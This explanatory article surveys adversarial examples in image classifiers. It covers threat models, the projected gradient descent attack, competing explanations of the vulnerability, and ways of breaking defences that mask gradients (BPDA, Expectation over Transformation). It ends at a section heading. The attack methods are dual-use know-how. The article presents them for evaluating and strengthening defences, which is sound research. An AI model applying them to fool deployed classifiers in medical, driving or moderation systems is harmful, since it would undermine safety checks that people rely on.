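# Adversarial robustness of neural networks as a safety concern

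## What is an adversarial example, and when is a network robust?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although the right answer has not changed. In the usual example, an attacker shifts the colour values of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a neural network that labelled the original correctly gives the altered version a different label, often with high confidence. Researchers call the change a perturbation, and they call a network robust to the extent that perturbations of a stated kind do not change its correct answers. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) put the literature at more than 3,000 papers in *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public benchmark of robust models.

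Most of that work concerns classifiers, which are models that sort each input into one of a fixed set of classes. An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. The network computes a score for every class from this list, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's parameters until its answers match the labels on a large collection of examples. Developers then test it on images that were not in the collection, and the share it classifies correctly is its standard accuracy.

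That figure rests on the assumption that test inputs come from the same statistical source as the training inputs and that nobody has chosen them to cause errors, as Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) explain in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*. An attacker deliberately violates this assumption. In their running example, a small, precise change to the image of a stop sign makes a network classify it as a yield sign.

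### How the weakness came to light

Spammers were evading learned filters well before deep networks became a concern, by disguising the words that filters looked for and adding words from ordinary mail. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017, first released in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues developed a general procedure for evading classifiers. Their attack used the classifier's formula to find the changes that would lower a file's "malicious" score fastest. They tested it on PDF malware detectors that count keywords. Deleting content can corrupt a PDF, so the attack only added keywords, and five to ten additions were almost always enough to get past a linear detector. An attacker without access to the detector did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 sample files and attacking that.

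Neural networks seemed much more robust in these tests because their scores were almost flat over large regions, so the search had no slope to follow and stopped. It resumed when Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew it towards legitimate files. They called the whole phenomenon evasion, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology still uses the term in its official taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

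The name "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues. They searched for the smallest perturbation that made a deep image network give a chosen wrong label, and for every network and image they studied, they found one that was hard to see. This contradicted researchers' assumption that a network that labels an image correctly will also label near-copies of it correctly. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, perturbations with a typical size of about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

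They also discovered transfer, in which an adversarial example made for one model fools another. When digits were perturbed to fool a network with two layers of 200 units, a smaller network with layers of 100 units misclassified 20.3% of them. It made no errors on digits with somewhat larger random noise. The larger network misclassified only 6.6% of the digits perturbed to fool the smaller one.

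A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed that adversarial examples arise because networks behave too much like linear models, and introduced a quick method of attack. The explanation is still disputed, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports direct measurements against it. The method is still used, and the arithmetic behind it remains the easiest way to see how a large number of tiny changes can add up.

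### What the attacker may do

Robustness has no meaning without some limit on the attacker. If an attacker paints a yield sign over a stop sign, the right answer changes, and a classifier that reads "yield" is correct. Researchers therefore begin with a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. The guide *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, on the grounds that a claim of robustness without one is either impossible to refute or trivially false.

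For image classifiers the statement takes a mathematical form. Let x be an image, y its correct class, and f(x + δ)_c the score that the network gives to class c once the attacker has added a perturbation δ. Let Δ be the perturbation set, the collection of all perturbations that the threat model allows. In the definition that Croce and colleagues use, a perturbation succeeds when

argmax_c f(x + δ)_c ≠ y and δ ∈ Δ,

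that is, when the highest-scoring class is a wrong one and the perturbation is within the rules. An untargeted attack needs any wrong class, while a targeted attack needs a particular one.

The set Δ usually contains every perturbation whose size is at most a budget ε. The two most common measures of size are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single input value, and the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32 colour images in ten classes, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, which lets each colour value, stored as a whole number from 0 to 255, change by at most 8. The usual ℓ2 budget is 0.5, with colour values rescaled to between 0 and 1.

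The budget has to be small enough that the right answer stays the same, and researchers have not always kept to this. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, mention a paper that reported 70% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.7. An attacker who can change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn every picture the same grey, so a correct test could not have produced that accuracy. Even a sensible budget is only a crude measure of whether two pictures look the same to a person. Croce and colleagues describe robustness to small perturbations of this kind as necessary but not sufficient.

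The threat model also covers what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters and any defence. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. A transfer attack requires even less access, because the attacker can build adversarial examples on a substitute model and submit them to the target. White-box access is now the normal test condition. It permits the strongest attacks and so the most accurate measurement, as *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains, and a defence that relies on secrecy fails once attackers learn the secret. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns against comparing attack success rates across threat models, since figures from different ones measure different risks.

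For a fixed threat model, robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Leaving the image unchanged is one of the allowed perturbations, so robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy. On the RobustBench leaderboard, an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network has a standard accuracy of 94.78% but a robust accuracy of 0.0% at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

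### How small changes add up

A simple linear classifier multiplies each input value by a fixed weight, adds up the products, and answers "A" if the total is positive and "B" if it is negative. A 32×32 colour image gives it 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 input values. If every weight is +0.01 or −0.01, no single value has much effect on the total. Changing one by the full 8/255, about 0.031, changes the total by only about 0.0003.

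An attacker who knows the weights lowers each value that has a positive weight and raises each value that has a negative one. Each of the 3,072 changes lowers the score, for a total drop of 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. An image that started at +0.5 ends at −0.46, so the answer changes from A to B.

If each value instead changes by the same amount in a random direction, most of the changes cancel. The typical movement of the score grows only with the square root of the number of values, and is √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017. This is about 1/55 of the movement the attacker achieves. To change the classification of the same image, the noise would have to move the score almost 29 standard deviations from its average. The two perturbations are exactly the same size by either norm and differ only in how they line up with the weights.

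The gap widens with more input values, because the worst-case change grows in proportion to their number while the change from random noise grows with its square root. For a 224×224 colour image and weights of the same size, the factor is 388 instead of 55. Under an ℓ2 budget, the largest possible change in the score is the budget times the Euclidean length of the list of weights. *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, by Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, derives the general result for all norms of this family. With a budget of 0.5, the largest change is 0.28, so the image with a score of +0.5 keeps its label. The classifier is therefore robust on this image under one common threat model but not the other.

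Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. A perturbation built from the signs of the classifier's weights, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, raised the error rate to 99%.

The square-root rule holds surprisingly well for deep networks, even though they are not linear. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that if the boundary between two classes curves only gently, random noise has to be about √d times as long as the worst-case perturbation to change the answer, where d is the number of input values. Their estimates closely matched their measurements on the leading image networks of the time. They also showed that in an intermediate case, where an attacker is restricted to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions, the perturbation needs to be only ten times as long as the worst-case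 perturbation, and so may still be invisible.

### Projected gradient descent

A deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, but near any given image, the gradient of the loss serves the same purpose. The loss measures how badly the network's scores fit the correct label. Its gradient with respect to the image shows, for each colour value, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose, and software computes it with the same algorithm it uses in training. The fast gradient sign method, introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues, changes every colour value by the maximum allowed amount in a single step, up or down according to the sign of the gradient.

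One long stride can go wrong, because the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and checks its direction before each. Biggio and colleagues had already combined gradient steps with a projection; Mądry and colleagues made the following version the standard test:

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the loss at the current point, and its gradient.
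3. Move every colour value by a small fixed step α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Project: set any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit, and keep all values in the valid colour range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then see whether the network's answer is wrong.
6. If the answer is still right, restart from another random point.

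In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))), where L is the loss, ∇ₓL its gradient and Π the projection. Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

Attackers restart PGD from several points because the loss has many separate peaks, and a climb from one starting point may end on a low one. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the peaks it reached were far apart but nearly equal in height. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, though they granted that isolated higher peaks might exist. More steps and restarts still strengthened the attack. On a network for handwritten digits, accuracy was 93.2% against 40 steps from one start and 89.3% against 100 steps from 20 starts.

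### Bounds from above and from below

Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on perturbed images to make it more robust. The table shows how much its measured robustness depends on the attack. Every row uses the same network and perturbation budget.

| Attack at 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD examples transferred from an ordinarily trained network | 86.0% |
| PGD examples transferred from a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
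| Fast gradient sign method, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |

A tester who had tried only the first kind of transfer would have reported that attacks barely reduce the network's accuracy. Finding a successful perturbation proves that the network fails on that image, but a failed search proves nothing, since a better one might have succeeded. Each figure in the table is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the lowest is the most informative.

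Combining attacks lowers the bound further, because different attacks succeed on different images. If two attacks each break 40 images in 100, and the second breaks 10 that the first missed, the network withstands both on only 50. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) applies this idea in AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. An image counts as safe only if all four fail. The RobustBench leaderboard, which uses AutoAttack, lists Mądry and colleagues' model at 44.04%.

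The exact number is hard to compute. Many networks consist of linear steps separated by switches called ReLUs, each of which passes on a positive value and replaces a negative one with zero. For any one setting of the switches, the network is linear and easy to analyse, but n switches have up to 2ⁿ settings. *Reluplex* (2017) proves that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids an explosion of computation in the worst case. The Reluplex algorithm puts off deciding how the switches are set and can often rule out settings without trying them. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes its use to verify properties of 45 networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each had 300 switches, far fewer than a modern image classifier. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) is a recent attempt to extend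 the approach to convolutional networks, a common design for images.

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget changes a model's answer on a given input. Methods that use less computation may fail to find a proof for an image that is in fact safe, so the share of images with both a correct answer and a certificate is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, and the two are often far apart. They nearly meet for one small network on the RobustBench leaderboard, with 32.24% of images certified and 32.64% still classified correctly after attack. Its designers trained it to be easy to verify, and its standard accuracy is only 44.73%.

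### Worst cases and ordinary ones

Images also change without an attacker, for example because of fog, a blurred lens or a different camera. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built standard tests for such changes and kept them separate from worst-case attacks. A corruption test averages a model's accuracy over many types and strengths of damage, while robust accuracy counts an image as misclassified if any allowed perturbation makes the model get it wrong. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a robust accuracy of 0.0% scores 73.46% on the leaderboard's corruption test, even though many of the corruptions are easy to see and the adversarial perturbations are not.

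Average accuracy is a fair guide to a network's performance when errors occur by chance, but it is of little use when someone stands to gain from an error, because that person can search for a rare input that fails and use it repeatedly. Bastounis and colleagues list passport control, medical scans, automated driving and content moderation among the uses at risk. The European Union's AI Act also requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit their vulnerabilities.

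## Why do neural networks have adversarial examples?

Researchers have not agreed on what causes adversarial examples. Proposed explanations include the geometry of inputs with thousands of values, the training data, and the way a network stores what it has learned. Several of these could be true at once, but they imply different ways to remove the weakness.

### Linearity and high dimension

Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) proposed that networks behave much like linear classifiers, so thousands of tiny changes to an input add up to a large change in the output. This explains why one-step attacks succeed and why random noise of the same size is harmless. But if a network were linear within the range of allowed changes, the gradient would be the same everywhere in that range, and further steps would not strengthen the attack. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples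 requires solving exponential misalignment*, object that repeated steps make the attack much stronger. Against Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, twenty small steps lowered accuracy about ten percentage points more than a single large step did.

Linearity is also an incomplete explanation. A linear classifier that puts most of its weight on a few strongly informative values can be quite robust. The classifier in the worked example was fragile because its weight was spread thinly over 3,072 values, and linearity does not explain why training would produce weights like that.

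### Predictive features that people do not use

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) built an artificial task in which training for accuracy makes a classifier vulnerable to adversarial examples. Each input has one strong feature, which matches the label 95% of the time, and many weak features that are nearly all noise. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each averaging +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, with noise of standard deviation 1. Each weak feature alone predicts the class only slightly better than chance. But the noise in their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so the average identifies the class more than 99% of the time, and a classifier trained for accuracy will rely on it. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can turn a mean of +0.03 into −0.03, which makes the average wrong more than 99%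 of the time.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that photographs contain features that are useful but not robust. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network learns to use both ears and tails and faint patterns that people never notice.

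Their main experiment tested this by relabelling images. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they chose a class at random and perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then gave the image that label, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". To a person, nearly all the images in the resulting training set look mislabelled. Yet a new network trained only on this set classified 63.3% of the original, unaltered test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help classify real images, rather than meaningless quirks of the first network.

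Gabriel Goh objected that the perturbations might also add faint visible cat features, and showed that this could account for a small part of the accuracy. In a second version of the experiment, which addresses this objection, Ilyas and colleagues gave all dogs the same new label, all ships another, and so on. A network relying on visible content would then learn to label every dog "cat", but accuracy on the unaltered test set was still 43.7%.

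They also started from unrelated images and built a training set that preserved only the features an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on this set produced a network with considerable robustness. When they used an ordinary network's features instead, the resulting network had almost no robustness.

The explanation also accounts for transfer, because networks trained on similar data will find similar faint patterns. Among five network designs, the first network's adversarial examples most often fooled those that learned most from the relabelled images. However, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer and from which a new network learns nothing useful, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples have other causes.

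### Does accuracy conflict with robustness?

In the artificial task, no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Under attack, the strong feature indicates one class and the weak features indicate the other. The same combination occurs without any attack in the 5% of cases where the strong feature is wrong, and a highly accurate classifier has to follow the weak features in those cases. It will then also follow them under attack, and so be wrong in the 95% of cases where the strong feature was right. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if the standard error rate is δ, robust accuracy is at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% at most 76%. Unlimited data would not change this, because the limit comes from the task itself.

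Photographs appear to differ from this artificial task in how well their classes are separated. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart images of different classes lie. The closest two images from different classes in the CIFAR-10 training set had an ℓ∞ distance of 0.212, almost seven times the usual perturbation budget. On all four data sets they examined, the gap was at least three times the budget after they set aside a handful of duplicates and very noisy images. When classes are more than two budgets apart, a perfect classifier exists. It assigns every input to the class with the nearest member, and no allowed perturbation can bring an image closer to a wrong class than to its own. No such classifier exists for the artificial task, because its classes overlap.

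Yang and colleagues blamed adversarially trained networks' loss of accuracy on training methods. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of its training images correctly but only 83.51% of test images, compared with 93.81% for an ordinary network. Under attack, the gap between training and test accuracy was 50 percentage points. Their most robust method had 48.58% accuracy under attack. Adding dropout, a standard technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, raised this to 52.32% without reducing standard accuracy.

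This is a good argument against an inherent conflict on these image sets, but a much weaker reason to expect that anyone can train the perfect classifier. That classifier needs the distance to every image a class could contain, and a developer has only a sample. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) makes this difference precise with a family of tasks. For each task, a perfectly robust classifier exists and a learning algorithm can always find a perfectly accurate one, but learning a robust one takes more data.

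### How much more data?

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) calculated how many more training examples robustness requires when two classes form round, noisy clouds of points in d dimensions. They set the noise so that one labelled example is enough for 99% accuracy, with the classifier using that example as its weights. Most of each weight is noise, which largely cancels out on a new input, but an attacker can align every change to the input with it. Averaging n examples shrinks the noise in the weights by a factor of √n. If the attacker can change each coordinate by up to ε, removing the attacker's advantage takes a number of examples proportional to ε²√d, and Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. For a fixed ε, going from 32×32 to 224×224 colour images would multiply the requirement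 by seven.

Their experiments fit the theory reasonably well. Under attack, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified its training images correctly but got only 47% of test images right. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, accuracy under attack was around 90%, with little difference between training and test images. They attribute this to the digits being almost pure black and white. In a second model, where inputs take only two values, rounding each value undoes the perturbation, and robust learning needs no more data than ordinary learning.

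Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved standard accuracy on MNIST when the training set was small. As they added data, the benefit disappeared, and eventually the robust network was less accurate than the ordinary one. More data therefore did not remove the trade-off between robustness and accuracy, at least over the range they tested.

### Too many features for the space

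Recent work investigates whether adversarial examples arise from the way networks represent features. Each layer represents an input as a list of numbers, and a feature often corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. A layer with 20 numbers has room for only 20 perpendicular directions, so if it represents 100 features, their directions must overlap, and activating one feature slightly activates others. This arrangement is called superposition. It works on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many features slightly so that their effects on other features add up.

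Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to pass 100 features through 20 units. They varied how rarely features occurred, which controls how many the network packs into those units, and so its degree of superposition. Vulnerability rose with superposition, apart from a dip where features settled into opposite pairs, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Their evidence from ResNet18, a real image network, is indirect. Sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a layer's activity into separate features, reconstructed robust versions of ResNet18 more accurately, as one would expect if those versions had less superposition. PGD attacks also raised the number of active features in the last layer from 126 to 351. Nobody can yet change superposition directly in a real network, so the experiment that would settle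 whether it causes vulnerability there has not been done.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) used an artificial task in which the true class could be computed after any perturbation. When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and PGD's perturbations closely matched those the researchers calculated from the overlaps between features (cosine similarity 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match). Non-robust features in the data cannot explain the successful attacks, because every input value in this task is genuine evidence for its class. Transfer of attacks between separately trained networks rose from 5% to 98% as correlations in the data forced the networks to arrange their features in the same way.

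The evidence from image classifiers is less clear. When Stevinson and colleagues compressed ten CIFAR-10 classes into two dimensions, the overlaps between the classes predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have no such compression before their final scores and are still completely vulnerable. If superposition makes them vulnerable, it must act largely in earlier layers, where researchers have barely begun to test for it. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples.

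### The dimension of "cat"

The paper that Salvatore and colleagues published in March 2026 starts from a different question: of all possible images, which ones does a network confidently call a cat? They define this set, the network's perceptual manifold for the class, as all images to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they begin with random noise and follow the gradient of the class's log-probability until the network passes the threshold. They then measure how many directions the samples spread over, with the participation ratio

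(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²,

where each λⱼ is the variance of the samples along one of D perpendicular directions. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along a single direction and D if it is equal in all of them.

The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 10 for natural images of one class. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on a very large collection of images and captions, scored above 135,000 out of 150,528. A prompt of random letters gave much the same result as "a photo of a bedroom". Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch between networks and people exponential misalignment, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

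A toy model connects dimension to fragility. Let the set be a d-dimensional ellipsoid at a random place in the D-dimensional cube of possible images. Its expected squared distance from a random image is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²,

where R is the ellipsoid's effective radius. The 1/6 is the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1, and every direction in which the ellipsoid has no extent adds that much. As d rises to 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50. Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The more robust ones had lower-dimensional sets that lay further from random images, although even the most robust had a participation ratio of about 250. In a few of their lowest-dimensional classes, samples began to look like recognisable horses, dogs and deer.

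The correlation is striking, but it does not show that high dimension causes the weakness. Changing every colour value by 8/255 gives a squared distance of only about 3, so even the full-dimensional ellipsoid in the toy model would usually be too far away for an attacker to reach. The sampling method is a more serious problem. Random noise varies equally in all directions, so if a network becomes confident after a tiny change to the noise, its samples are still almost pure noise and have a high dimension for that reason alone. The measured dimension may then largely reflect how easy the network is to fool. Nor did anyone measure the dimension of the human concept. Photographs from a data set stand in for everything a person would recognise as a cat, which also includes drawings and noisy pictures.

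### Do robust networks see what people see?

If robustness depends on matching human perception, we might expect robust networks to categorise images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), using four highly robust classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They searched the output of an image generator for pictures on which two classifiers confidently disagreed, for example where one classifier's label was "lion" and the other's was "garbage truck". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each of 1,008 pictures.

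The four classifiers matched individual participants' choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority vote of the other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be near 50%, because on every picture a person had to agree with exactly one of the two classifiers. However, no classifier scored well above that average, and simulations showed that one with human-like judgement would have scored above 85%.

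Seventeen other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Neither a model's size nor its robust accuracy correlated significantly with its agreement with participants, though 17 models are too few to rule out a modest correlation.

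These results count against treating higher robust accuracy as evidence that a network's categories are more human-like. Adversarial training constrains a network only within a small distance of its training images, and Reznik and colleagues' pictures lay outside that range. The results do not refute Salvatore and colleagues, who claim that robustness requires a closer match with human perception and also find that the best networks are far from such a match.

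### Will larger models lose the weakness?

If linearity in high dimension is the main cause, fragility depends more on the number of input values than on the number of parameters. A larger network that takes the same images should be about as fragile, and one that takes larger images should be more fragile. If non-robust features are the cause, greater capability would not solve the problem either, since a better model will find more of the faint patterns that predict labels. Ilyas and colleagues expect the problem to last for as long as training does not explicitly discourage the use of these patterns. On tasks like the artificial one of Tsipras and colleagues, robust accuracy falls to zero as standard accuracy approaches 100%, so improving standard accuracy would eventually make models less robust. Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest that image classification does not force this trade-off,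 and that better training could improve both kinds of accuracy.

The role of scale is clearer if adversarial examples result from too little data. Robust training should then improve with larger data sets, and the lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) conclude from theoretical results that it also needs many parameters. Under the superposition explanation, robustness depends on the ratio of features to dimensions. A larger model has more dimensions but may also represent more features. Gorton and Lewis argue that if superposition is the primary cause, making a model robust means giving up some of the capacity that superposition provides, so a robust model would have to be larger than an ordinary one of equal ability.

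Salvatore and colleagues argue that networks will remain vulnerable to adversarial examples until training shrinks the set of images they confidently assign to each class. CLIP's enormous training set did not shrink it. Adversarial training partly does, and among Reznik and colleagues' 17 robust classifiers, the larger ones tended to withstand more attacks. None of the explanations gives a reason to expect larger networks to be more robust without adversarial training.

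## Why do defended networks often look more robust than they are?

A network can pass a robustness test simply because the attack was weak. The designers of a defence usually run the first test themselves, and it is easy for them to stop once the standard attacks fail. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty published, peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Many of them had a fault called gradient masking, which keeps attacks from finding errors that are still there.

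### Multiplying the scores by 100

Masking can be as simple as a change of scale. Consider a network with two classes that gives the right class a score 5 higher than the wrong one. The network's last step turns scores into probabilities, and the wrong class gets 1/(1 + e⁵), or about 0.007. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the right class's probability. Its gradient with respect to the image is

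∇ₓL = p_wrong · ∇ₓ(z_wrong − z_right),

where z stands for a score and p for a probability. PGD uses only the sign of this gradient, so a factor of 0.007 does no harm.

Multiplying both scores by 100 doesn't change which is higher for any image, so the network's decisions and its true robustness stay the same. But the margin grows from 5 to 500, and the wrong class's probability falls to about 10⁻²¹⁷. The 32-bit arithmetic common in deep learning rounds positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero, so the computed gradient is also zero. PGD then never leaves its random starting point. However many steps it takes, it tests the network only on random noise, which networks easily withstand, and the network is counted as robust on that image. The same happens on every image with an original margin above about 1, so a network with a robust accuracy of zero could score close to its standard accuracy.

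An attacker who suspects this can divide the scores by 100 again, or use z_wrong − z_right as the loss, which involves no tiny probabilities. Even switching to 64-bit arithmetic, which can represent 10⁻²¹⁷, would make the attack work again on this image.

### Other ways for a search to fail

Sometimes an attack fails because it maximises the wrong loss, even though the gradient is accurate. Suppose there are three classes, and one perturbation gives the right class a probability of 0.34 and the others 0.33 each. The network is still correct, and the cross-entropy is 1.08. Another perturbation gives the right class 0.45 and one wrong class 0.55. The network is now wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.80, so an attack that maximises cross-entropy will choose the first perturbation over the second. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020)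 calls such a loss inconsistent and reports that many tests of defences relied on one. More computation does not help, because even a perfect search for the highest loss can end on an image that the network classifies correctly.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied three kinds of defence whose design necessarily hides the gradient, each of which needs a different remedy. The first kind includes a step with no usable slope, such as rounding. The second makes random choices each time it runs, so the gradient for one run is a poor guide to the next. The third repeats a computation so many times that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

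### Approximating a step that has no gradient

JPEG compression is a common defence that uses rounding. It removes fine detail from an image before the classifier receives it, and may remove the perturbation too. The slope of a rounding step is zero almost everywhere, so no useful gradient passes back through the compression.

Athalye and colleagues' remedy is to run the real compression when computing the network's answer, but to treat it as if it had left the image unchanged when computing the gradient. If g is the compression and f the classifier, the approximation is

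∇ₓf(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x).

This works because a compressed image is nearly the same as the original. Each step of the attack points slightly the wrong way, but over many steps the errors matter little. The general method, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), allows any smooth substitute for the non-differentiable operation. The substitute must be used only to compute the gradient. When Athalye and colleagues also used it to compute the network's output, the attack became much weaker or failed completely.

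Athalye and colleagues used BPDA against thermometer encoding, which replaces each colour value with a string of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the value either leaves the string as it was or flips a digit, so an attack has no useful gradient to follow. The designers combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that figure with the designers' own attack. They then replaced each jump with a gradual ramp in the gradient computation, and accuracy fell to 30%. In the same study, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which didn't use the encoding, kept 47%. The encoding had made the network less robust, because the attack used in training was too weak to improve its robustness much.

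BPDA depends on a good substitute for the defence. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares several input-cleaning defences and finds that blurring and JPEG compression change unaltered images little, while defences built on image generators change them considerably. Treating the generator-based defences as if they did nothing gives a misleading gradient, and a tester who relies on that gradient will overrate these defences.

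### Averaging over randomness

Xie and colleagues proposed a defence that resizes each image to a random side length between 299 and 330 pixels, then pads it to 331 pixels with the image at a random position. This gives about 12,500 combinations of size and position. Their strongest attack searched for a perturbation that worked against a small, fixed set of these combinations, and it reduced accuracy to 32.8% on the images the network had originally classified correctly. They dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible".

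An attacker does not need to try every combination. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) draws fresh random choices r₁, …, rₙ at each step and averages the gradients:

∇ₓ E[f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇ₓ f_rᵢ(x).

The average gradient points towards a perturbation that works for most draws, including ones the attack never sampled. With EOT, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong all ten times. Another random defence switches off some of a network's units at each run. To defeat it, the attack needed to average over only ten draws per step. Its designers had tested it against an attack that took a single gradient step.

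Averaging can also weaken an attack. If some random draws fail under one perturbation and others under another, the average direction may not work well against either group. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that this made EOT attacks ineffective against some random defences, and designed an attack that concentrates on the most vulnerable draws.

### Defences that search at test time

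PixelDefend, also from 2018, tries to undo the perturbation before classification by searching near the input for an image to which a model assigns a higher probability. Computing an exact gradient requires backpropagating through every step of that search. For example, multiplying the gradient by 0.9 at each of 1,000 steps scales it by about 10⁻⁴⁶, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, while multiplying by 1.1 at each step gives a factor too large to represent.

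The designers claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and gave vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required as reasons not to attack the whole defence. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to leave the search out of the gradient computation, and accuracy fell to 9%. They also argue that slowing an attack from one second to ten does not make a network more robust.

Their other remedy is to search only among images that the defence g would leave unchanged. If h generates such images from a list of numbers z, then g(h(z)) = h(z), and the attacker can adjust z without differentiating through the defence's search. Against Defense-GAN, which replaces each handwritten digit with the closest one its generator can produce, this approach found adversarial examples that a perfect version of the defence would have left unchanged. The real version searched imperfectly and altered them, so the attack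 failed. BPDA succeeded against the real version on only 45% of images.

### Seven of nine, then thirteen of thirteen

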